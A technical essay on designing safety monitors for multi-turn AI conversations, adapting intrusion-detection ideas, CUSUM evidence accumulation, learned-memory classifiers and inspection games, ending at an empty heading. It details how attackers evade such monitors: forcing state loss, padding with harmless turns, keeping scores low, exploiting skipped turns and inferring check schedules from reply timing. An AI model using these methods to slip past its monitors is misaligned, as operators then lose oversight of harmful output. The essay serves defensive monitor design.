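A detector has to delete old records, because otherwise an attacker could open connections until the detector ran out of memory. But attackers can exploit deletion too. In the "Sneakers" attack, described by Ptacek and Newsham, the attacker sends part of an attack, waits for the detector to delete its record of the connection, and then sends the rest. To shorten the wait, the attacker can open many meaningless connections to push the old record out of memory.

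Restarting a detector also deletes its records. Handley and colleagues point out that operators have to restart detectors occasionally, for example to change their settings. An attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can therefore expect it to outlast a restart.

A detector that only copies traffic also "fails open", so traffic continues unchecked if the detector stops working, which attackers can try to cause. FreeBSD's *security/zeek* lists flaws, fixed in Zeek 8.0.9, that let remote computers make Zeek's stored state grow without limit. Leres (2026), in *security/zeek*, lists several more memory-exhaustion flaws, rated high severity, which the developers fixed in August 2026. Kreibich (2026), in *Zeek 9.0 Development Update*, describes four separate efforts to scan Zeek's code with AI agents, which led to many security fixes. Attackers who get hold of a conversation monitor's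 code can scan it with the same kind of tools.

A conversation monitor can lose state when a user returns after a long pause, memory fills up or a server restarts. Losing a cached verdict does no harm, but if the monitor loses its record of suspicious turns and treats the conversation as new, those turns no longer count against the user.

An auditor can test this by building up a suspicious conversation, deleting its stored state and then sending a harmless turn. The monitor should run a full analysis of the whole history.

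A conversation monitor can recover lost state much more easily than a network intrusion detector can. Old packets are gone, but the application normally resends the earlier turns with every request, so the monitor can rebuild most of its state by rereading them. Rereading can't recover turns that were removed from the history or warnings from the user's other conversations, so the monitor should keep those in storage that survives a restart.

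Rebuilding lost state can itself overload the monitor. If a restart wipes the state of 10,000 conversations of 20,000 tokens each, the monitor has to read 200 million tokens to rebuild it. The operator can avoid most of this by saving the state before a planned restart and restarting a few servers at a time.

If a monitor deletes its oldest records first when memory runs short, an attacker could erase a suspicious record by opening enough new conversations. Handley and colleagues suggest that a normalizer should instead give up connections that aren't making progress. A conversation monitor could delete the records with the lowest risk scores first and limit how many conversations each account can keep open.

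### Choosing what happens after a failure

Suricata's *Exception Policies* describes the useful practice of deciding in advance how the detector responds to each kind of failure, such as full memory, a connection that Suricata joins midway or an error in a protocol parser. The operator can choose to drop the connection, let it pass with less inspection or take no special action. By default, Suricata blocks after most of these failures if it sits in the path of the traffic, and takes no special action if it only listens. Developers can simulate lost packets, full memory and software errors to check that Suricata responds as intended.

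The same failures have close counterparts in a conversation monitor.

| Failure in Suricata | Counterpart in a conversation monitor | Suggested response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for connections is full | The monitor has no room for another conversation's state | Run a full analysis on every turn of that conversation | More computation when the system is already busy |
| Suricata joins a connection midway | The monitor has no state for a conversation already under way | Rebuild the state from the full history before releasing the next reply | One slow reply |
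| The software that interprets a protocol fails | The full analysis times out or returns an error | Try again, then withhold the reply | Users lose service if the fault persists |

Withholding replies lets attackers interrupt the service by overloading the monitor. Handley and colleagues raise the same concern about normalizers that block traffic when they run out of memory. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting how much monitoring work one account can cause.

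### Boundaries that an attacker can predict

Suricata collects stream data into chunks, set to 2,560 bytes in the manual's example, and inspects each chunk instead of searching the stream after every packet. An attacker who knew where the chunks end could arrange an attack around the boundaries, so Suricata randomizes their size by default, which is the recommended setting. Waiting for a chunk to fill can delay detection, so most of Suricata's protocol parsers trigger an inspection as soon as they have read a complete request or response.

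A monitor creates similar boundaries if it analyses a conversation in fixed blocks. If it reads turns 1 to 10 together and then turns 11 to 20, an attacker can put half the evidence at turn 10 and half at turn 11. The fixed reading limits of Hu and colleagues' detector are just as predictable. If a monitor runs a full analysis every tenth turn, an attacker who learns the schedule can complete an attack between two analyses. With random intervals, the attacker can't be sure of finishing before the next analysis, but how much this helps depends on how often the analyses run.

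Overlap is a better fix for evidence split across two blocks. If each block has ten turns and begins with the last five turns of the previous block, any six consecutive turns fall within at least one block, but the monitor reads most turns twice. The monitor still misses evidence spread more widely, which only a longer block or a full analysis can bring together.

Suricata runs a check after a complete response. The equivalent for an AI safety monitor is to run a check before each reply reaches the user, or before an AI agent acts. A monitor that waits for a block of ten turns to fill may detect a harmful reply several turns too late.

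### Attacks padded to look normal

Even a detector that has the right text, keeps its state and checks everything can miss an attack designed to resemble normal activity. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies pH, a detector that runs on the computer it protects. pH records the requests a program makes to the operating system, learns which sequences of six requests occur in normal use, and reacts to unfamiliar ones.

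The researchers trained pH on hundreds of file downloads over two days and confirmed that it detected a published attack. They then searched for harmless requests that could hide the attack when placed between its steps. No amount of padding worked, because the attack needed three kinds of request that couldn't occur without creating an unfamiliar sequence. So they replaced the attack with eight requests that would do similar harm without those three kinds. This time, it took a few hours to find a suitable sequence, which was about 135 requests long and in which every group of six looked normal.

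The study checked the sequence against the records of normal behaviour but didn't build a working attack from it. It also tested only one attack on one program, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

In a conversation, harmless detours can serve as padding, and almost any polite question will do. Wagner and Soto's advice to designers also has useful counterparts:

- The detector should examine the details of each request. pH registered that a program had opened a file, but not which file. A change test that measures only the topic might similarly register a question about solvents but miss the quantity.
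- It should record which requests fail. For a conversation monitor, this means recording the assistant's refusals.
- It should define normal behaviour as narrowly as possible. A boat shop can treat most chemistry questions as unusual for its customer service assistant, while the operator of a general-purpose assistant can't.

Wagner and Soto also assume that attackers know how the detector works and can approximate its records by studying similar computers. They recommend that anyone proposing a new detector analyse how such an attacker might evade it.

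### How far the comparison holds

TCP has a written specification, although it leaves some unusual cases unclear. Developers can also send test packets to a Windows or Linux computer and record which ones it accepts. When a detector rebuilds a stream incorrectly, they can reproduce the error and fix it. Mismatched histories and lost state are equally concrete problems in a conversation monitor. An engineer can check whether two texts are identical, or whether a restart erased a record, without deciding what counts as harm.

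No comparable specification defines when a conversation becomes harmful. A question about solvent vapour may come from someone who wants to prevent a fire or to start one. Mishra and colleagues found that guard models can differ greatly even on the same text. Developers can't emulate the receiver either, because the harm may depend on what the user already knows and what they do with the reply.

Li and colleagues bring some of the precision of a protocol to conversations by writing forbidden patterns in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "once A has happened, B must never follow". Software can check such a rule exactly, but the system first has to decide from ordinary language whether A and B have happened, and that decision can be wrong.

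Normalization doesn't transfer well to conversations, because rewriting an ambiguous question can change what the user asked. The assistant could ask what the user means, but an attacker can lie in the reply. Rewriting an ambiguous packet, by contrast, usually leaves a legitimate connection working, although Handley and colleagues note that some changes break network diagnostic tools.

An operator can therefore reasonably expect the history check and the recovery of lost state to work in every test, because each has a definite right answer. For the classifier's judgments, the operator can only measure the error rate and decide whether it is acceptable.

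## Carrying evidence forward instead of a verdict

A monitor that stores only the verdict "safe" keeps no record of how close the decision was. Suppose it gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags any turn that reaches 0.8. In the boat conversation every turn scores 0.1, and in an escalating conversation every turn scores 0.7. After 15 turns, the stored state for both is "safe". A monitor that adds up the scores can tell them apart, because fifteen scores of 0.7 are much stronger evidence than one.

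### A total that rises and falls

The usual way to keep such a cumulative score is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each turn, the monitor updates the total:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the score of the new turn and *k* is a fixed amount the monitor subtracts each turn. The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. The designer sets *k* between the typical scores of harmless turns and attack turns. If these average 0.3 and 0.7, a natural choice is *k* = 0.5, so that the total tends to fall in harmless conversations and rise in attacks.

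With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the escalating conversation gains 0.2 per turn and triggers the alarm at turn 20. The boat conversation stays at zero.

The "max" in the formula stops the total from falling below zero. Without it, a user could delay the alarm by starting with harmless turns. Twenty turns scoring 0.1 would bring the total to −8, and it would then take 60 turns scoring 0.7 to raise the alarm instead of 20.

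Harmless turns in the middle of an attack still help the attacker. A turn that scores 0.1 subtracts 0.4, which cancels two turns at 0.7, so an attacker who inserts one harmless detour after every two suspicious turns never triggers the alarm. The designer can limit how much a single turn subtracts. With a limit of 0.1, the same attack triggers the alarm at turn 38. The limit also causes more false alarms, because the total now climbs in a harmless conversation where slightly more than a third of the turns score 0.7. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a sustained period of low risk before clearing a conversation.

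These settings are also too slow for short attacks. A score can't exceed 1, so each turn adds at most 0.5 and the alarm takes at least eight turns to trigger. Many Crescendo attacks succeed within three. The monitor therefore needs either a single-turn alarm as well or a scale, such as log-odds, on which one very suspicious turn counts for more. The log-odds of a risk score *r* are the logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*), so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and a score of 0.99 becomes 4.6.

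### What a skipped turn does to the total

When a monitor skips turns, how it fills in the missing scores can determine whether it ever raises an alarm. Suppose every turn would score 0.7, but the monitor scores only the odd-numbered ones.

| Treatment of skipped turns | Total after turn 20 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No turns skipped | 4.0 | Turn 20 |
| Record a score of zero | 0 | Never |
| Leave the total unchanged | 2.0 | Turn 39 |
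| Repeat the last score | 4.0 | Turn 20 |

Recording a skipped turn as zero is an easy mistake, because software often fills in missing numbers with zeros. But in this formula, a zero counts as strong evidence that the turn was harmless. Each scored turn adds 0.2 to the total, then the skipped turn subtracts up to 0.5 and the total falls back to zero.

Repeating the last score looks best in the table, but it lets one harmless turn count several times. If the attacker sends a harmless message whenever the monitor is likely to read it, the monitor will also treat the unread turns as harmless.

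Leaving the total unchanged is the safest of these options, because the monitor then records nothing about a turn it hasn't read. The alarm still needs 20 scored turns, which takes until turn 39 here and would take until turn 381 if the monitor scored only one turn in 20. The monitor should also log which turns are missing, so that a later full analysis can score them and add them to the total.

None of this helps if the attacker keeps every score at or below 0.5, because the total then stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. Lowering *k* to 0.4 would catch a steady score of 0.5, but it would also leave less room for ordinary variation in harmless conversations.

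### What the optimality theorem assumes

CUSUM is popular partly because it is provably the best rule under a criterion from the statistician Gary Lorden. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) describes this criterion. The operator decides how long the monitor should run, on average, between false alarms. Among all rules that meet this requirement, CUSUM has the shortest expected detection delay in the worst case over all possible change times and earlier observations.

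In its standard form for separate observations, such as turns, the theorem assumes that:

- the monitor sees every observation;
- the observations are independent of one another;
- they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it;
- the change is permanent;
- each step adds the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is after the change than before it.

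The log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. The simpler *x*ₜ − *k* is proportional to it if the scores before and after the change follow bell curves of the same width and *k* is halfway between their averages.

When the assumptions hold, accumulating evidence works very well. In the continuous-time model that Ramtin and colleagues use, the average time between false alarms is proportional to *e*ʰ − *h* − 1, while the detection delay is proportional to *e*⁻ʰ + *h* − 1. Raising *h* from 4 to 8 makes false alarms about 60 times rarer and the delay only 2.3 times longer. (This *h* is measured in log-likelihood ratios, so it isn't comparable with the 4 in the boat example.)

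Conversations don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. Each message depends on the previous ones, nobody knows the distribution of scores in future attacks, and an attacker can return to harmless questions at any time. CUSUM may still be useful in a conversation monitor, but the theorem gives no guarantee there.

### CUSUM on a model's activations

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor based on CUSUM. Before each reply, the monitor takes activations from the assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, and compresses them into 69 numbers. Five of these measure the activations along directions associated with refusing requests, and a small trained network computes the other 64. Another network converts the 69 numbers into a risk score. The monitor takes the log-odds of that score, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total.

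If the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns eight times with messages sampled from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. In each simulation, a small model predicts how the 69 numbers would change. The alarm sounds early if the attack messages push the total much higher than the harmless ones do.

The researchers tested the system on more than 30,000 generated attacks and on harmless conversations about the same topics. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. "Lead" is the average number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply.

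| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulated turns | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| Simulating attack messages only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 turns |

With CUSUM, the system raised fewer false alarms, but it also caught fewer attacks and caught them later. Raising the alarm threshold instead would involve the same kind of trade-off, and the table doesn't show which would work better.

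How early the alarm comes depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues required two of three classifiers to flag it. If one is enough, the alarm comes an average of 1.53 turns after the harmful reply. A language model also wrote the harmless conversations, and the GradSafe results showed how much such tidy conversations can overstate a detector's performance. All the tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and an operator using a different model would have to find the refusal directions again and retrain the networks.

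The researchers also shuffled the order of the turns, which cut the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633. Much of the evidence was therefore in the order, which a simple sum mostly ignores. A user who asks about solvents and then closed garages can get the same total as one who asks in the reverse order.

### Learned memory

A recurrent neural network can take order into account. It keeps a vector as its stored state and updates the vector after each turn. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, from the security company Highflame, use a vector of 2,048 numbers. The update is:

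new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × proposed state

This resembles a moving average, except that the network computes the weight *z* separately for each number on every turn. It can learn to keep a suspicious detail for a long time and let small talk fade. The final classifier uses both this memory and the latest message, so it can also catch an attack contained in a single message.

In a test on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. That implies it wrongly flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Its F1 score, which combines the 83% and 86% figures, was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best existing guardrails tested. It took 19 milliseconds per turn.

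The comparison probably makes the task look easier than it is. The jailbreaks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so length alone helped tell them apart. Most of the jailbreaks and harmless conversations also came from different collections, and the harmless ones included 200 conversations about calling software functions. A network can learn such differences in style without learning to recognise escalation. DeepContext raised the alarm after 4.24 turns on average, but Albrethsen and colleagues don't report how often the alarm came before the harmful reply.

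Mishra and colleagues' tests of learned memory are more informative because their harmful and harmless conversations are equally long and cover matching topics. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework feeds a recurrent network eight measurements per turn, including topic drift, disclosed information and the trend in refusals. On their first benchmark, the network scored an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.598 for a fixed weighted sum of three signals.

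The researchers then had a language model reword the templates behind the benchmark, and the network's score fell to 0.829 because part of its success had come from recognising the original wording. A version trained to ignore which kind of attack it was processing scored 0.919 on both benchmarks. But when that version was trained on four kinds of attack and tested on a fifth, its average score fell to 0.647. When the fifth kind was requests split into fragments, it scored 0.259, which means it usually ranked the harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks.

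A small change in the alarm threshold also changed the results sharply. The network flagged every chat in a sample of harmless ShareGPT conversations at a threshold of 0.476, but none of 1,000 at 0.492. The researchers used those 1,000 chats to choose the higher threshold, so the zero isn't an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. They also report that the network caught 90% of attacks at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks in the same set of conversations, so an operator shouldn't rely on these figures without repeating the test.

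Skipped turns are harder to handle when the monitor's memory is learned. With CUSUM, the designer can see exactly how a missing turn affects the total, but a recurrent network trained only on complete conversations may react unpredictably to gaps. The developer should train and test it on conversations with the same pattern of missing turns that will occur in use.

### Keeping the requests themselves

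A monitor can also carry forward the text and judge it again as it grows. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026) tests this approach on decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into subtasks that each look harmless. Its dataset contains 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a harmless-looking decomposed version. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

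The monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. Each time a new subtask arrives, it evaluates all the subtasks so far. It achieved a 93% defence success rate, outperforming Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and latency by 50%. It remained robust when attackers mixed in many random tasks or used automated red-teaming.

Because the monitor keeps the subtasks, it can reinterpret an early one when a later one reveals its purpose. A monitor that keeps only a running total can't do this, because the total doesn't record what the early subtask was. The monitor still checks every turn and saves by using a small model for each check, so the 93% saving doesn't apply to a monitor that leaves some subtasks unread.

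### An audit with far worse results

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited this type of monitor with CUSUM as the alarm rule. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 on each of six open models. The attacks split harmful goals across turns, and 2,526 of them succeeded.

| Outcome of the attack | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 306 | 2,220 |
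| Did not succeed | 523 | 2,951 |

The monitor flagged 12.11% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so alarms were slightly more common when the attack had failed. It flagged only 12.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model, where 75.7% of conversations ended in a jailbreak. It flagged 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, where only 21.0% did.

The auditors attribute the result to the missing drift. Each message was polite and harmless in isolation, so it scored about the same as an ordinary message and the total had no tendency to rise. Adding up scores can strengthen a weak signal, but if attack turns score the same as harmless turns on average, no choice of *k* and *h* will separate the two reliably.

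This is a warning about one combination of scores and rule, not a failed replication of the 93% result. The original monitor had no CUSUM rule. Pratap and colleagues chose it because the original framework didn't specify how to accumulate evidence. They also used a different set of attacks and pooled results from two scorers, one of which only looked for keywords. A keyword scorer would probably miss politely worded attacks, and the pooled figures don't show how well the other scorer, a language model, did by itself.

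The conversations that "did not succeed" appear to be failed attacks, which many operators would want to know about, so the 15.1% isn't a false alarm rate for ordinary users either. With only four turns, a cumulative score also had little time to build up.

Even so, the low detection rate is hard to dismiss because the attackers weren't trying to evade the monitor. The most useful response is to improve the scores that go into the total by judging each turn in the context of the earlier ones, including the assistant's replies. A question about how long vapour lingers might score 0.2 by itself and 0.7 after a discussion of solvents, ignition and closed garages. Before choosing *h*, the designer should check that *x*ₜ − *k* is positive on average in recorded attacks and negative on average in ordinary conversations.

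### An opponent who moves slowly

Even against a good scorer, an attacker can move more slowly. Ramtin and colleagues worked out how much this helps. They model the evidence as random noise around a level that rises by *μ* when the attack begins. They favor the defender by assuming the detector is set with the best possible threshold for the true *μ*. They define damage as *μ* multiplied by the detection delay, so a faster attack does more damage per unit of time.

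Let *γ* be the average time between false alarms. For a fixed *μ*, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of *γ*, so the operator can make false alarms very rare without delaying detection much. But if the attacker knows *γ* and reduces *μ* to about 1/√*γ* or less, the delay becomes proportional to *γ*, and the detector takes nearly as long to flag the attacker as to flag an innocent user by chance.

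Their formulas give these values for *γ* = 10,000:

| Strength of the attack, *μ* | Average delay | Damage before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,636 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,365 | 9 |

An attacker who moves extremely slowly goes unnoticed for a long time but achieves little. Attackers do the most damage at an intermediate speed, and this maximum damage grows in proportion to √*γ*. To halve it, the operator has to accept four times as many false alarms.

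The limit on damage is less reassuring for conversations than for something like slow electricity theft, because harm in a conversation doesn't have to grow steadily. One reply may contain everything the attacker wants. The model is more useful for showing how late an alarm can come. If one unit of time is one turn, most of the delays in the table are far longer than any ordinary conversation, so the attack would be over before the alarm went off.

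A single conversation may be too short to reveal a problem, even when nobody is hiding it. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied whether detectors could detect a fall in a language model's accuracy during a 100-turn conversation. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 80% and false alarms limited to 5%, they had an 80% chance of detecting a drop within 33 turns only if it was about 50 percentage points. With six conversations pooled turn by turn, they could detect a drop of 20 points, and with 18 conversations, a drop of 10.

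Those simulations used right-or-wrong answers, which carry less information than a graded risk score, so the exact numbers don't apply to safety monitors, but the benefit of pooling should carry over. Keeping a total for each user as well as for each conversation gives weak evidence more time to add up. The per-user total needs its own threshold, because someone who uses the assistant all day has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

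Şenol also found that accuracy in the real conversations began falling at the first turn, before the detectors had established a baseline. An attack can also start at the first turn, so the operator should set *k* from other users' ordinary conversations.

### Skipping when nature decides, and when an attacker does

In the early 2010s, Taposh Banerjee and Venugopal Veeravalli introduced a version of CUSUM that deliberately skips observations. They designed it for cases where each observation uses up a limited resource, such as a sensor's battery. The total can fall below zero after evidence that all is well. The detector then stops observing and adds a fixed amount to the total for each observation it skips. It starts observing again when the total gets back to zero, so stronger evidence of normality leads to a longer break.

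They proved that the detector can skip any chosen fraction of observations before a change, and the ratio of its delay to that of ordinary CUSUM still approaches 1 as the operator makes false alarms rarer. The detector skips mostly while conditions are normal, because after a change new observations push the total up and it soon stops skipping.

The proof doesn't justify a monitor that skips turns. It covers a change that begins at the worst possible moment, since the designer can limit the length of each break, but it assumes that the change continues whether or not the detector is observing. This holds for a worn bearing, which keeps vibrating while its sensor is off, so the sensor will pick up the vibration when it comes back on. It need not hold for an attacker, who can behave well whenever the monitor is reading.

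If harmless questions bring the total down to −1.2 and the monitor adds 0.4 for each skipped turn, the attacker gets three unread turns, which is enough for many Crescendo attacks. By the time the monitor resumes reading, the attacker can be asking about varnish again. Every recorded score is low, and the total doesn't show what happened in the skipped turns.

A change test gives the attacker even more influence because it decides whether to skip a turn based on that turn's text. The attacker can word harmful turns to resemble the reference point, so the monitor skips them and never adds them to the total. Running some full analyses at times the attacker can't predict weakens this link between harm and skipping.

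The operator can also avoid gaps in the total by scoring every turn with a method that uses little compute, such as the activation probe from Cunningham and colleagues, and skipping only the full analysis. An attacker then has to keep the probe's scores low on every turn, including the ones where the harmful material appears.

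## Scheduling full re-evaluations

An attacker who keeps every distance and score low can get past both the change test and the cumulative score, so a monitor also needs full analyses that run regardless of those signals. The operator has to decide when to run them, because running one at every turn of a 50-turn conversation, with 400 tokens per turn, would mean processing 510,000 tokens in total.

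### What each schedule guarantees

| Schedule | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval, such as every fifth turn | At most four turns in a row pass without a full analysis | An attacker who knows the schedule can act between analyses |
| Independent random checks, such as a 20% chance at each turn | Every turn has the same chance of an analysis, whatever happened before | The longest gap has no limit |
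| Checks triggered by events or risk | Every listed event and every score above the threshold leads to an analysis | Attacks that trigger nothing |
| A check before any consequential reply or action | Nothing on the operator's list goes out unread | Harm that isn't on the list |

All four guarantees are about when the analysis runs, and the analysis may still reach the wrong verdict.

A full analysis reads the whole conversation, so one at turn 10 can find harm from turns 6 to 9. By then the user already has the replies, though the analysis can still lead the operator to suspend the account. In the calculations below, a harmful stretch is the run of turns over which an attack unfolds, and it counts as missed if no full analysis runs on any of those turns. To catch attackers who leave as soon as they have what they want, the monitor should run a last analysis once a conversation has gone quiet,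 which uses 20,000 tokens for a 50-turn chat.

### Regular or random checks

Running a full analysis every fifth turn uses 400 × (5 + 10 + ... + 50) = 110,000 tokens. Running one with a 20% chance at each turn uses 0.2 × 510,000 = 102,000 tokens on average. The monitor can also keep the five-turn interval but secretly pick one of the first five turns as its starting point, which uses between 94,000 and 110,000 tokens, and 102,000 on average.

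These figures assume that the classifier reprocesses the whole conversation each time. Skipping re-evaluations saves much less with a key-value cache, so scheduling matters most when the operator can't use one or when the classifier writes out long reasoning for each verdict.

Suppose a harmful stretch lasts four turns. If the attacker knows that the monitor reads turns 5, 10, 15 and so on, they can always fit the stretch between two analyses. If the monitor still reads every fifth turn but starts at a secret, randomly chosen turn, only one of the five possible starting points misses the stretch, so it escapes 20% of the time. If the monitor instead has an independent 20% chance of reading each turn, the stretch escapes 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

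Running a full re-evaluation every five turns always puts two of them in any ten-turn stretch. If each turn instead has an independent 20% chance of triggering one, a ten-turn stretch has none 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

Regular checks do better because they are evenly spaced. Independent checks sometimes fall on neighbouring turns and leave long gaps elsewhere, and an attack that starts at an arbitrary turn is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one. On average, the first check comes on the third turn of an attack when checks follow a regular schedule with a secret starting turn, and on the fifth turn when they are independent.

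An attacker who needs only one harmful turn escapes 80% of the time under either schedule. The operator can lower that rate only by running more analyses or by aiming them at the turns most likely to be harmful.

A fixed interval that starts at turn 1 works especially poorly for short conversations. A monitor that first reads the conversation at turn 5 would miss every three-turn Crescendo attack while it was happening.

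### How response times reveal the schedule

Keeping the schedule's start secret helps only while the attacker can't tell which turns the monitor analyses. If the monitor holds each reply until the analysis finishes, replies on those turns arrive later. Suppose an analysis adds 500 milliseconds, and reply times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds. An attacker who sets a threshold halfway between the two average reply times would classify about 84% of turns correctly, using only each turn's reply time, and could confirm the pattern by observing more turns.

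Once the attacker knows that the monitor read turn 3, they also know that it will read turn 8 next. They can place the four-turn stretch in turns 4 to 7, where it escapes analysis every time instead of 20% of the time. With independent checks, knowing that the monitor read turn 3 doesn't help the attacker, because turn 4 still has a 20% chance of being analyzed.

The published measurements come from caches rather than monitors, but they suggest this kind of inference is practical. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to detect caches that seven companies shared between their users. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, detected caching at the provider Fireworks from an average difference in response time of about 40 milliseconds, using 250 pairs of requests. A full analysis of a long conversation could easily add a longer delay.

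Attackers can't always detect caching from response times. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the time gap between cached and uncached requests grows with larger models and longer reused text, but shrinks under heavy load because queuing delays hide it. In Fahey's tests, OpenAI's response times didn't clearly show whether a request had used the cache, but the company's usage reports listed how many tokens came from it. An operator should therefore keep the monitor's work out of usage reports and bills as well.

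The operator can hide the timing of full re-evaluations by delaying every reply equally, but this slows the service for everyone. Alternatively, the monitor can release the reply and run the analysis afterwards, although the analysis can then stop only the next reply. The privacy detector in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) works in a similar way. Its three stages take about 0.1 milliseconds, over 100 milliseconds, and much longer, but a slow check delays only the sharing of cached work with other users.

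### Checks that miss

Suppose each full analysis has a 60% chance of catching an attack, independently of the others. If the monitor has a 20% chance of running a full analysis on each turn, it has a 12% chance of catching the attack on that turn, and a ten-turn attack escapes with probability 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28%. If the monitor instead runs a full analysis every five turns from a secret starting turn, it analyses the same attack twice, and the attack escapes with probability 0.4² = 16%.

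Treating the classifier's results as independent is optimistic, because it reads mostly the same text each time. At the other extreme, the classifier would always recognise 60% of attacks and never the other 40%. The escape rate over ten turns would then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.107 = 46% with independently scheduled checks and 40% with regularly scheduled ones. More frequent checks couldn't bring it below 40%.

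In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard on red-team conversations, giving it the conversation so far at every turn. It still caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On another dataset, a classifier trained specifically for that dataset caught nearly all the harmful replies. Beyond a certain point, then, an operator gains more from a better classifier, or a second one that makes different mistakes, than from more frequent checks.

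Each additional analysis also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each analysis independently has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless conversation, ten analyses will flag almost 10% of such conversations. Schirmer and colleagues choose their threshold based on the probability that a safe conversation triggers an alarm at any step.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied similar choices in arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic model in which an inspector spreads *m* inspections over *n* periods. The inspectee sees each inspection and decides when to break the rules. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, which ends the game, but it can't detect earlier ones.

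If getting caught carries no penalty beyond ending the game, the inspector should make every set of *m* periods equally likely. A monitor with ten analyses for 50 turns would have a 10/50 = 20% chance of running one on the first turn. If it had used four after ten turns, the chance at turn 11 would be 6/40 = 15%. A four-turn stretch would escape analysis about 40% of the time, almost the same as with independent checks. Regular spacing would work poorly in this game because the inspectee could predict later inspections from earlier ones.

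The inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already committed undetected. This is convenient for a monitor, because the number of violations it has missed is unknown.

The model also gives a reason to avoid a fixed quota of analyses per conversation. If the inspector announces the random schedule and sticks to it, the inspectee breaks the rules only after the inspections run out. With ten inspections in 50 periods, an average of 3.6 periods remain after the last one, which is long enough for a short attack.

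Unlike the inspector, a real monitor handles conversations of unknown length, can miss attacks when it runs an analysis, and can still detect earlier harm in a later analysis. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why visible quotas are dangerous than for setting exact probabilities.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time", the longest an inspector can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. For a monitor, this is the number of turns an attack needs, which can help set the longest gap between full re-evaluations. If an attack needs three turns, the monitor must run a full re-evaluation at least every third turn to guarantee that one happens during the attack.

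### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any moment by moving, but each move carries a fixed penalty. Players learn whether the other has moved only when they move themselves. A player's score is the share of time spent in control minus the penalties for moving. For a monitor, a full analysis corresponds to a defender's move, and a harmful stretch to a period of attacker control.

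The best timing for the defender depends on what the attacker learns:

- **The attacker learns nothing during the game.** Equal intervals with a random start beat independently drawn random intervals of the same average length. The proof assumes that the attacker also moves at equal or independently drawn intervals. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a later study of insider threats, still uses this strategy to model regular defensive checks.
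- **The attacker learns when the defender last moved.** Equal intervals now fail badly. The attacker moves immediately after each of the defender's moves and keeps control almost all the time, unless the defender moves so often that attacking no longer pays.
- **The defender's chance of moving is the same at every moment.** This is the continuous version of independent checks. Knowing the time of the last move no longer helps the attacker, whose best response ignores it.

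An attacker may be able to adapt to the schedule without being told it. *QFlip* (2019) presents a FlipIt player that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to its opponent.

One strategy that works well in the FlipIt game would be harmful in a monitor. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues improved the defender's score by 15–140% by adding a fixed wait after each move, followed by a random delay. The wait helps in FlipIt because it saves the defender moves, and brief attacker control does little damage. In a conversation, a guaranteed wait of three turns could be long enough for a whole attack.

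FlipIt also assumes that the game goes on forever, that every move works and that each move uses the same amount of the defender's resources. But a full analysis can fail, and it takes more compute as the conversation grows. The main result that carries over is that the choice between regular and random checks depends on whether the attacker can tell when the checks run. An operator who isn't sure should assume the attacker can.

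### Risk-based checks in a finance agent

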